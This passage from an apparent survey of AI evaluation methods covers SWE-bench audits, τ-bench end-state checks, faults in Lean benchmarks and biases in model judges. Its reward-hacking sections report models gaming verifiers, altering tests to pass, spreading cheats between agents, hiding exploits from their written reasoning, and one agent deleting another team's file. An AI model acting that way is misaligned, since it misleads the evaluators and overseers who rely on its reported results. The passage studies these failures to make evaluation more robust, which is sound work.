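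A high score is much weaker evidence about false accepts, since a wrong patch that passes also raises the score. Rajan tested 100 of the revised tasks and found that 23 still accepted a wrong patch. Like the earlier figures, this is a share of tasks, not of the patches that models submit. Agents can also pass by interfering with the checks or copying the published fix. The revised benchmark tries to prevent this by cutting off the network and grading each patch on a fresh copy of the project.

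SWE-bench Verified was retired 18 months after its release, and the recommendation of its successor lasted less than nine months. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should publish a coding leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be particularly useful when comparing two equally skilled models, because a lead that comes from memorizing faulty tasks should shrink once those tasks are removed.

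### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

Maintainers sometimes reject code that passes every test, because they also care whether it is readable and follows the project's conventions. In a March 2026 study, four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents as if deciding whether to merge them into the project. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

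The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%. A merge decision is partly a matter of opinion, so the researchers divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if 60% of a model's patches pass the tests and maintainers would merge 25%, the raw gap is 35 points. Dividing 25% by 0.68 gives about 37%, which reduces the gap to 23 points.

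Across five models, the adjusted merge rate averaged 24 points below the test score, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after allowing for inconsistent reviewers. The adjustment assumes that maintainers judge a good patch from a model as strictly as one from a person, which is plausible but hard to check.

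The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and these are false accepts by any definition. They rejected others for poor style or needless length, which are false accepts only if "right" means ready to merge. So even when a SWE-bench score accurately measures whether code works, it can be a poor guide to how much work an agent would save a developer.

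The researchers don't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review, and better prompting might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The reviews covered 95 of the 500 tasks. Maintainers worked without the automated checks they usually run, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

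Newer models still fall well short on criteria of this kind. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the grading criteria for *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. A patch that meets all the essential criteria earns a weighted score for the rest, so these percentages are not merge rates. The tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench, so style and design can't account for the whole shortfall.

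One result in the merge study seems to contradict the February audit, in which OpenAI found faults in 82 of 138 tasks. The merge study's researchers had assumed that a maintainer would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, they had maintainers review 31 failed patches on 27 issues, and only one of the issues (3.7%) had a valid patch.

Much of the difference comes from the samples. OpenAI began with tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are a common reason for such failures, so faulty tasks were concentrated in that group. The maintainers looked at failures from a range of agents on three projects, which did not include pylint or sympy. Some of those agents were much weaker, and weaker agents fail mostly because their code is wrong.

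The two groups also judged different things. The engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while the maintainers decided whether a particular patch deserved to be merged. A faulty test doesn't cause a false rejection if the patch is bad anyway, and the maintainers wouldn't have counted a working but badly written patch as valid. The sample was also small, and one case in 27 issues is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

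The low figure therefore doesn't apply to today's agents. Faulty scoring accounts for a larger share of an agent's failures as the agent improves, which also happened on CORE-Bench.

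## Automatic checks on agents' work and formal proofs

An agent that works for a shop or an airline changes things such as an order in a database or a file on a computer, instead of submitting an answer to be marked. A program can score this work by comparing the final database or files with a target, a method called end-state checking. The agent can reach the target in any way, so whoever writes the check doesn't have to predict how a conversation will go.

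Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) use end-state checks in *τ-bench*, which has 115 tasks in a simulated shop and 50 at a simulated airline. The agent receives the company rules and a set of tools for reading and changing the company's database. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The right outcome is to return only the bottle. After the conversation, a program checks that the database matches a copy in which only that return has happened. It also checks that the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64", the two savings. The agent has to pass both checks.

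This scoring uses no model grader, although the simulated customer may behave differently between attempts. An ambiguous instruction could lead the customer to ask for something that doesn't match the target. To find such cases, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and examined the tasks that agents rarely passed.

They acknowledge that a pass may not be enough to show success. The shop's rules require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before processing a return. An agent that skips this step leaves the database in the same state as one that asks, so the scorer gives both the same result.

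A company also needs its agents to be consistent. Yao and colleagues report pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, whereas pass@k is the probability that at least one does. If c of n attempts at a task pass, the estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k). OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 61% of shop tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the agent must have been reliable on some tasks and erratic on others.

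### Passing by doing nothing

Some customers in τ-bench ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the target is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing also passes.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that such requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent that returned only empty responses would therefore score 38% on the airline tasks, compared with 35% for the GPT-4o agent. GPT-4o must have failed some of the tasks that the inactive agent passed, presumably by making changes it should have refused. Repeated attempts wouldn't reveal the problem, because an inactive agent passes the same tasks every time, so its pass^8 is also 38%.

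These tasks still belong in the benchmark, since refusing is part of the job. But the scorer must distinguish an agent that looked up the ticket rules from one that did nothing. Evaluators could pair each forbidden request with a similar one that the rules allow, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. They can also publish the score of an agent that does nothing. Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues' *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), in which a model has to build a customer-service agent, would benefit from this. The best setup passed 23.9% of the simulated conversations, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many an inactive agent would pass.

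Zhu and colleagues audited ten agent benchmarks and found faults in the scoring of seven, in the tasks of seven, and in how all ten reported results. For end-state checks, they recommend that the target include every state a successful agent could produce, that the scorer check that the agent changed nothing unrelated to the task, and that the required change be too complex to happen by accident.

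A scorer can pass failed attempts if it checks for a sign of success instead of success itself. For one type of attack in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack web applications, the scorer searched the database log for a command that could appear there even if the attack had failed. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

End-state checks can also reject correct work. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, some of which use live websites. The scorer finds results by their position in a page's code, so 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks stopped working when the sites changed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one leading agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points. That is probably an upper limit, because it equals the share of tasks that broke, and the agent might have failed some of those anyway.

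### What Lean can and can't certify

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Its core program, the kernel, checks every step, so it can reject a flawed argument that reaches the right answer. If the kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement. But someone has to write that statement, usually by translating a problem from ordinary language, and the kernel doesn't check whether the translation matches the writer's intended meaning.

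Suppose a problem concerns negative integers, but the translator mistakenly declares n to be a natural number. In Lean, the natural numbers start at 0, so none is negative. The statement "for every natural number n, if n < 0, then n = 7" is therefore true, because no n can contradict it. It would also be true with any other conclusion, including "n is not 7". Such a theorem is called vacuous, and a model can prove it without doing any of the mathematics in the original problem.

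*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports a less obvious case in an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The translation defined N as the smallest period of a repeating sequence by requiring that no smaller number be a period. But shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero always counts as a period. No positive N could meet the requirement, which made the theorem vacuous.

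Lean's arithmetic can also change a statement's meaning, even when the formula looks the same as the original. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers and any number divided by zero as 0, so the translator may need to rule these cases out.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks for such faults on about 10,000 problems from five benchmarks and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 findings, and a program could certify the fault in 398 of them, for instance by finding a counterexample to the statement or showing that its assumptions contradicted one another.

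Neither figure is an error rate, because the audit counted different versions of the same benchmark separately and one statement could produce several findings. Many of the 4,833 findings were only possible problems. On ProverBench, one of the five benchmarks, a language model reviewed 427 warnings and dismissed 150 as false alarms. ProverBench accounts for 208 of the 398 certified faults, mostly because its files declare axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

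Some of the faults lowered scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 flawed statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two models proved none of them, and the scorer counted these problems as the models' failures. After the researchers corrected the statements, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved three and Kimina-Prover-8B proved two.

Other faults raised scores by making a statement easier than the original problem. When people repaired weakened statements in ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, the models' pass rates fell. An AI system called Aristotle also proved a formal version of an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that version was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the translation mistake until the system found a trivial proof.

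The software around the kernel can also have faults. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean could make a proof appear successful even though the kernel had not checked it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report at least three such proofs among those claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. They recommend stricter checking tools that limit which axioms a proof may use.

Finding a bad translation is harder because it requires understanding the original problem. GPT-5.2 checked 92 problems for translation faults and found 91% of the known ones. But only 24% of its warnings were right, so an expert would still have to read most of the statements.

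### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Expert inspection is practical when there is only one short statement to read. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, concerns the zeta function, which is closely related to the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from the negative even integers, every complex number at which the function equals zero has real part 1/2.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. Lean's kernel checks those lines, so people need to inspect only the formal statement and the definitions it uses.

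The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks, which help to rule out a software fault like the one that affected DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Rubinstein (2026) confirmed both the result and a version of only 76,000 lines in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Even with a much shorter proof, someone needs to inspect the statement.

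The amount of inspection needed therefore depends on the number and length of the statements, not the length of the proofs. FormalMath, the largest benchmark in the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, has 5,560 statements, and few of them will get as much attention as the Riemann hypothesis. Formal statements about software can also be long. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof of correctness, had to revise its specification many times before it matched the behaviour they intended.

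### Satisfying the check without doing the task

Models can also learn to pass a check without doing what the evaluator wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. This can happen without any tampering, as in a test from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026). A model gets descriptions of several trains, some going east and some west, and has to find a rule that explains the difference. A good answer might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. The checker tests only whether the answer gives the right direction for each train in the example, so a list of the eastbound trains also passes.

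To catch such lists, Helff and colleagues changed the trains' names but kept their properties, then applied the model's answer to the renamed trains. A rule about red cars still works after this change, but a list of the old names doesn't. The table shows the results on the 250 hardest tasks. The last column is the sum of the two before it, which is the score the original checker would have given.

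| Model | Found a real rule | Passed without one | Score under the original checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The original checker would have scored GPT-5 Nano about 26 points above GPT-5, although Nano found a real rule in only 3% of the tasks. Nano passed 184 tasks without finding a real rule, while GPT-5 passed only one that way. The checker's false-accept rate f, the share of wrong answers it accepted, was about 76% for Nano and less than 1% for GPT-5.

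*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave agents tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts, such as processing data, analysing logs and speeding up programs. One program recomputed the right results outside the agent's environment, while another searched the record of the agent's actions for exploits, such as altering the evaluation or skipping required steps. The second program could therefore find an exploit even when the agent's result was right. Harder versions of the tasks required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts.

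| Model | Right results, standard tasks | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Across all 13 models in the study, exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9% on standard tasks and from 1.2% to 22.3% on hard ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 got nearly the same share of results right but had different exploit rates, so a capable model doesn't inevitably have a high exploit rate. Training seems to affect the rate. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but R1-Zero's later training relied on rewards for successful outputs, and its exploit rate was more than 20 times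 as high. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those rewards.

Current models also differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of 20 models, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Small differences between models mean little because each variant ran only five times. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

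Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using. The cheating rates also can't show how much of another benchmark's score comes from cheating, because opportunities to cheat differ between benchmarks.

### Why a check can become less valid

Every check described here measures a proxy, something that usually accompanies success but isn't the same thing. A wrong answer written without regard to the check will rarely pass it. But training rewards any answer that passes, so a model can get better at satisfying the proxy without getting better at the task.

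The observed score, s = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f, can then rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a checker never rejects right answers (r = 0). A model with a true accuracy of 50% and a false-accept rate of 5% scores 52.5%. If further training lowers its accuracy to 45% but raises the false-accept rate to 40%, its score rises to 67%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical study of training with automatic rewards, derives conditions under which this happens.

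Stronger models don't always exploit checks more. GPT-5 almost never did so on the train puzzles, probably because it could solve many of them without exploiting the check. Exploitation seems to depend on whether passing the check is easier for the model than doing the task. This would explain why all 13 of Thaman's models had higher exploit rates on hard tasks. More computing effort can also help a model find a shortcut. GPT-5 Mini passed no train puzzles without a real rule at low effort, but it passed 32 this way at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort.

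### Making checks harder to exploit

A stricter check can remove the incentive. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a small open model on the train puzzles, rewarding one with the original checker and the other with the renaming test. After about 250 steps, the first copy's score on the renaming test levelled off while its reward kept rising. By step 500, the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10 for the first copy and almost zero for the second. The experiment covered only one kind of puzzle, and renaming helps only where names shouldn't affect the answer.

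*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing a checker directly before using it in training, instead of waiting for a trained model to exploit its faults. Evaluators can run such tests too. About the simplest is to run the checker on an agent that does nothing, which would have exposed the problem in τ-bench.

Isolating the scorer prevents an agent from reading or changing the files that determine its score. Zhu and colleagues found that agents in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, could alter the tests and score 100% without doing any of the work. Thaman found that restricting access to files, protecting the evaluation and verifying each step together reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of correct results hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). Thaman expects the benefit to shrink as models find subtler exploits.

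When agents work together, evaluators may also need to isolate them from one another's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents, some of which could see their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated as well. The rate was still 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

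Telling models not to cheat helps, but not reliably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more.

Kouremetis found the cheating by auditing a transcript of every run. Without the added instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were invalid. An auditor has to examine the agent's actions as well as its stated reasons. In Thaman's study, the model's written reasoning gave no explanation for 28% of exploits, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed them. Auditing all 1,518 transcripts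 in Kouremetis's study is a lot of work. An evaluator can use a language model to decide which passes count, but the scoring then relies on a model grader.

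## How model judges decide, and their biases of order, length and style

A model judge without an answer key receives a prompt containing the task, the output and instructions for judging it. The judge may have to score one output, choose between two, or answer yes or no for each criterion in a list called a rubric. A program then turns the judge's reply into a number.

### Scores, choices and rubrics

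To score a summary of a news article, for example, an evaluator gives the judge the article, the summary, a description of a good summary and a scale, such as 1 to 5. The judge replies with a score, sometimes after explaining its reasoning, and a program extracts the number. Another method averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 3, the summary scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6. G-Eval, one of the two 2023 papers that made model judges popular, used this method, which produces fewer ties than whole-number scores do.

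For a choice between two summaries, often called pairwise judging, the prompt contains the article and both summaries, labelled A and B. The prompt that Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, used for legal documents requires the judge to answer "A" or "B" and lets it comment on each. Other prompts allow a tie. The simplest result is a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. If the models have faced different opponents, the evaluator can fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength θ such that

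P(A beats B) = exp(θ_A) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B))

A model whose strength is 0.7 higher than its opponent's wins about 67% of the time. Neither strength nor win rate measures absolute quality, because a model can win most of its comparisons against poor opponents.

A rubric for the summary might award two points for reporting the council's decision and one for giving its reason, and deduct a point for each invented fact. In Yang and colleagues' rubric prompt, the judge answers yes or no to each item that earns points and counts how often each fault occurs. The program then calculates the score. A summary that reports the decision and the reason but invents one fact gets two points out of three.

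### Agreement with people is not accuracy

The original case for model judges was that they agreed with human preferences. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people's choices between two answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

That rate of agreement has hardly changed since. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench in March and April 2026. Leaving out ties, the judges agreed with the human experts on 79% to 85% of comparisons, although the models ranged from Mixtral 8x22B, released in 2024, to the best of early 2026. Agreement has probably stayed level because people disagree among themselves, so even a perfect judge couldn't match all of them.

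Norman and colleagues warn that such percentages overstate how well the judges agree with experts, because some agreement happens by chance. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.51. Chance explains only part of the gap, because with three possible verdicts and a one-in-three rate of chance agreement, 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77. The rest probably comes from ties, which the percentage excludes and on which judges and people often disagree.

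Even perfect agreement with people wouldn't show that a judge recognises correct answers, because people can prefer wrong ones. Suppose voters choose the correct answer in 70% of pairs and a judge agrees with them in 85%. The judge could be correct in as few as 55% of pairs, if the voters were right in every disagreement, or as many as 85%, if they were wrong in every one.

### JudgeBench

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested whether model judges prefer correct answers. They argue that judges should compare answers first on whether they follow the instructions, then on correctness, and on style only if the answers are equal in both respects. They say that on hard questions, people may choose the answer that looks more plausible or is longer.

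The benchmark uses questions with answer keys from MMLU-Pro, LiveBench and a coding benchmark. GPT-4o answered each one several times. For each question that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, the benchmark pairs a right answer with a wrong one. Because one model wrote both answers, they are similar in style, and a judge can't do well by favouring a particular model. A second model checked for answers that the scoring program had rejected only because of their format. The benchmark has 350 pairs, of which 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding.

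Each judge compared every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and got no credit if it chose a different answer each time. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o scored 50.9%. A judge that tossed a coin each time would choose the right answer twice in only 25% of pairs, so GPT-4o did somewhat better than random guessing, although Tan and colleagues describe its score as no better. Prompting GPT-4o to write its own answer first raised its score to 56.6%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before it replies, scored 80.9%.

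Scores are much higher now. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose the right answer in 93.1% of pairs shown in one order. GPT-6 Astra chose the right answer in both orders for 92.9% of pairs. Scores depend on the prompt and settings as well as the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.4% in this study, where judges gave a verdict without a written explanation, and 96.4% in Norman and colleagues' study. The two studies may also have treated ties differently.

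Judges that perform about equally on MT-Bench can differ widely on JudgeBench. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the human experts on MT-Bench almost equally often (84.1% and 84.8%), but they scored 66.4% and 95.6% on JudgeBench. An evaluator who compared only their agreement with the experts might have chosen Llama because it was cheaper, and got a far worse judge of correctness.

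A judge's accuracy was also close to its accuracy at solving the same problems. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. The gap was wider within some subjects. GPT-4o was better at judging than solving in mathematics (75.0% against 58.9%) but worse in coding (59.5% against 73.8%). This may be because finding a mistake in someone else's algebra is easier than doing the problem, whereas judging a program without running it requires tracing what it does.

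A score of 93% doesn't carry over to every task. The wrong answers in JudgeBench come from a 2024 model, and newer models may make mistakes that are harder to spot. Li and colleagues also had three judges decide whether general answers contained made-up claims, without a source to check them against. GPT-5.4 did best, but it matched only 56% of the human labels on a balanced set, while its average confidence was 96%. Some of those labels may be wrong, since the researchers found many faulty ones in another part of the same dataset. Still, the judges' confidence didn't indicate whether their verdicts matched the labels.

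### Order

Order bias, or position bias, is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The standard test is to swap the two answers and count how often the judge's verdict on which is better changes. The table shows Li and colleagues' results on JudgeBench. The middle columns split the pairs with changed verdicts into those where the judge chose whichever answer came first and those where it chose whichever came second.

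| Judge | Changed verdicts | Chose first both times | Chose second both times | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28.3% | 83 | 16 | 52.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.9% | 36 | 48 | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.6% | 9 | 77 | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.9% | 8 | 37 | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.7% | 14 | 16 | 83.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.9% | 1 | 2 | 92.9% |

GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 3 Flash changed their verdicts about equally often when the two answers were swapped, but only Gemini strongly favoured one position. Reporting only how often the first answer won would make GPT-OSS seem little affected by order, although its verdicts changed on a quarter of the pairs.

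The bias also varies with the task. GPT-4.1 mini changed only 8.7% of its verdicts on RewardBench, an easier set of pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 only slightly favored one position on MT-Bench. But on SummEval, a set of news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) lists 908 comparisons in which order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. The model chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one. Evaluators therefore need to run the swap test on their own task.

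Some verdicts change even without a swap. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two judges sometimes reversed their verdicts when given the same prompt twice, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. In a small check by Li and colleagues, GPT-OSS changed 8 of 91 repeated verdicts and GPT-6 Astra changed none of 96. Some of the changed verdicts in the table are therefore probably noise. An evaluator can estimate how many by repeating some comparisons in the same order.

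A stable judge can still be biased. One that always chose the first answer, for example, would be perfectly repeatable. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B was among the most repeatable of the 21 judges in Norman and colleagues' study, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, but it had the largest order bias. Its rate of choosing the first answer was 19 points away from an even split.

The way a program reads the verdict can exaggerate order bias. To save time, some programs check whether "A" or "B" is more probable as the judge's first token instead of letting it write a reply. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, examined 924 pairs where the judge's own reply would have begun with something else. Swapping the order of the answers changed 89.7% of the verdicts read from the first token, but only 47.5% of those read from the full reply. In most of their tests, the method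 hardly affected the judge's accuracy, so it mainly distorts measurements of bias.

The usual remedy is to show both orders and combine the results. If p(A, B) is the judge's probability for the first answer when A comes first, the combined probability for A is

½ [p(A, B) + 1 − p(B, A)]

Suppose a judge gives the first answer a 0.9 probability of being better when A comes first, and 0.7 when B comes first. A's probability is then 0.9 in the first order and 0.3 in the second. The average is ½ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.6, so A still wins, but by a much smaller margin than in the first order alone. If the judge only gives letters, the evaluator can count contradictory verdicts from the two orders as a tie.

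Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls and removes a preference for one position, but it usually doesn't make the judge better at telling which answer is right. Of the 18 judges that Li and colleagues tested in both orders, only Gemini 3 Flash became significantly more accurate, gaining 6.1 points on 270 JudgeBench pairs. When a judge contradicts itself on a pair, its original verdict is often no better than chance. For four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the original verdict was correct on 47% to 51% of those pairs, compared with 60% to 69% of the others. A contradiction is therefore a useful sign that a person or a stronger judge should look at the pair.

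### Length

Length bias is a judge's tendency to favor longer answers more than their content deserves. This lets developers easily raise a model's score by training it to write more.

AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, adjusts for length with a regression. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues predict each verdict from three things: which model is competing, how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, and how difficult the instruction is. Leaving out difficulty for simplicity, the prediction is

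P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m + b·d)))

where m is the model's advantage, d is a measure of the difference in length, and b is how strongly the judge responds to it. After fitting the regression, they set d to zero and recalculate the win rate as if the two answers were equally long. If m is 0.2 and b·d is 0.6, the predicted win rate is 69%. Without the length term it falls to 55%, so most of the model's apparent lead was associated with longer answers.

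Longer answers are sometimes better. If a model writes more because it includes a step that the baseline leaves out, the regression removes credit that the model earned, because it can estimate how verdicts vary with length but not why. It also corrects only the average, so individual verdicts are as biased as before.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations, even with expert human judges. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate), and practising lawyers compared them. The better document was nearly always longer. The researchers then took 300 of these comparisons, kept the excellent document, and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. The same lawyers preferred the excellent document 70.3% of the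 time before the rewrite and 43.7% of the time after it.

If length helped the excellent document before the change as much as it hurt afterwards, the effect of length is half of the 26.7-point drop, or 13.3 points. The excellent document was originally 20.3 points above an even split, so length accounts for about two thirds of its advantage (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 94%). The longer rewrites may also have contained better analysis, in which case some of the effect isn't bias.

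Length bias may be small in recent model judges. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict on MT-Bench was below 0.011 for all 21 judges they studied, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test didn't hold quality constant. If longer answers are often better, even a fair judge should choose them somewhat more often, so the correlation should be above zero. The researchers also used only one prompt and caution against assuming that the problem has gone away.

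With an answer key, an evaluator can test for length bias more cleanly by comparing how often the judge picks the longer answer with how often the longer answer is right. Li and colleagues did this for JEV, a low-cost judge that returns a probability for each verdict and writes no text. In JudgeBench pairs whose answers differed in length, the longer answer was right 50% of the time and JEV chose it 46% of the time, so JEV showed no preference for longer answers.

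### Style

Style bias is a preference for a tone, level of detail or type of formatting that doesn't make an answer more correct. An evaluator can isolate it by changing the presentation while keeping the content fixed. RM-Bench does this with a right and a wrong answer to each question, both written in three styles from plain to elaborate. A judge that responds only to content should be equally accurate whichever styles are paired.

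Li and colleagues ran this test on 500 questions. When both answers had the same style, GPT-6 Astra was right 91.8% of the time and JEV 85.4%. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell 1.7 points to 90.1%, while JEV's fell 8.8 points to 76.6%.

The same bias can raise a judge's measured accuracy. On everyday chat questions, JEV was 10.1 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra when the right answer was more elaborate, but 9.1 points less accurate when the wrong answer was more elaborate. If the good answers in a test set are also the well-presented ones, the test will favour the judge with the stronger bias.

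*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google issued guidance in October 2026 recommending a separate judge prompt for each criterion, such as accuracy or tone, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy. This requires one call per criterion, and Lagonsin reports no measurement of how well it works. An evaluator can also remove headings and bold type before the judge reads the answers, but this doesn't change their tone or level of detail. Removing formatting is also a mistake when presentation is part of the task, as in a report for a client.

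These remedies don't guarantee that a judge scores answers on their content, and some judges have accepted answers with almost none. Judges may also favour their own answers, which the next section covers.

### Rubrics against pairwise choice

A rubric seems to protect against these biases, because the judge has to look for particular things instead of forming a general impression. Yang and colleagues tested whether rubrics give better results on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a closing checklist or analysing a motion to dismiss. Fifty-one lawyers made 1,530 pairwise choices and gave 1,539 rubric scores, using rubrics legal experts had written for each task. Eight models then judged documents using both methods.

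The table shows how often the lawyers and five of the models ranked the document written to a higher standard first. Guessing would give 50%, and tied rubric scores count as half a correct ranking.

| Judge | Pairwise choice | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
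| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

Pairwise choice did better than rubrics for the lawyers and for all eight models. The lawyers also took less time with it, a median of 1.9 minutes per choice compared with 4.7 minutes per rubric.

Length makes this result much harder to interpret. A judge that always chose the longer document would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time, so a high figure in the pairwise column could reflect good legal judgement or a preference for length. The researchers repeated the comparisons with the lengths reversed, but only for the lawyers. Some models do seem to have relied on surface features. GPT-5.4-mini matched the intended order more often than the larger GPT-5.4, and its choices were also easier to predict from measures such as word count, sentence length and number of headings.

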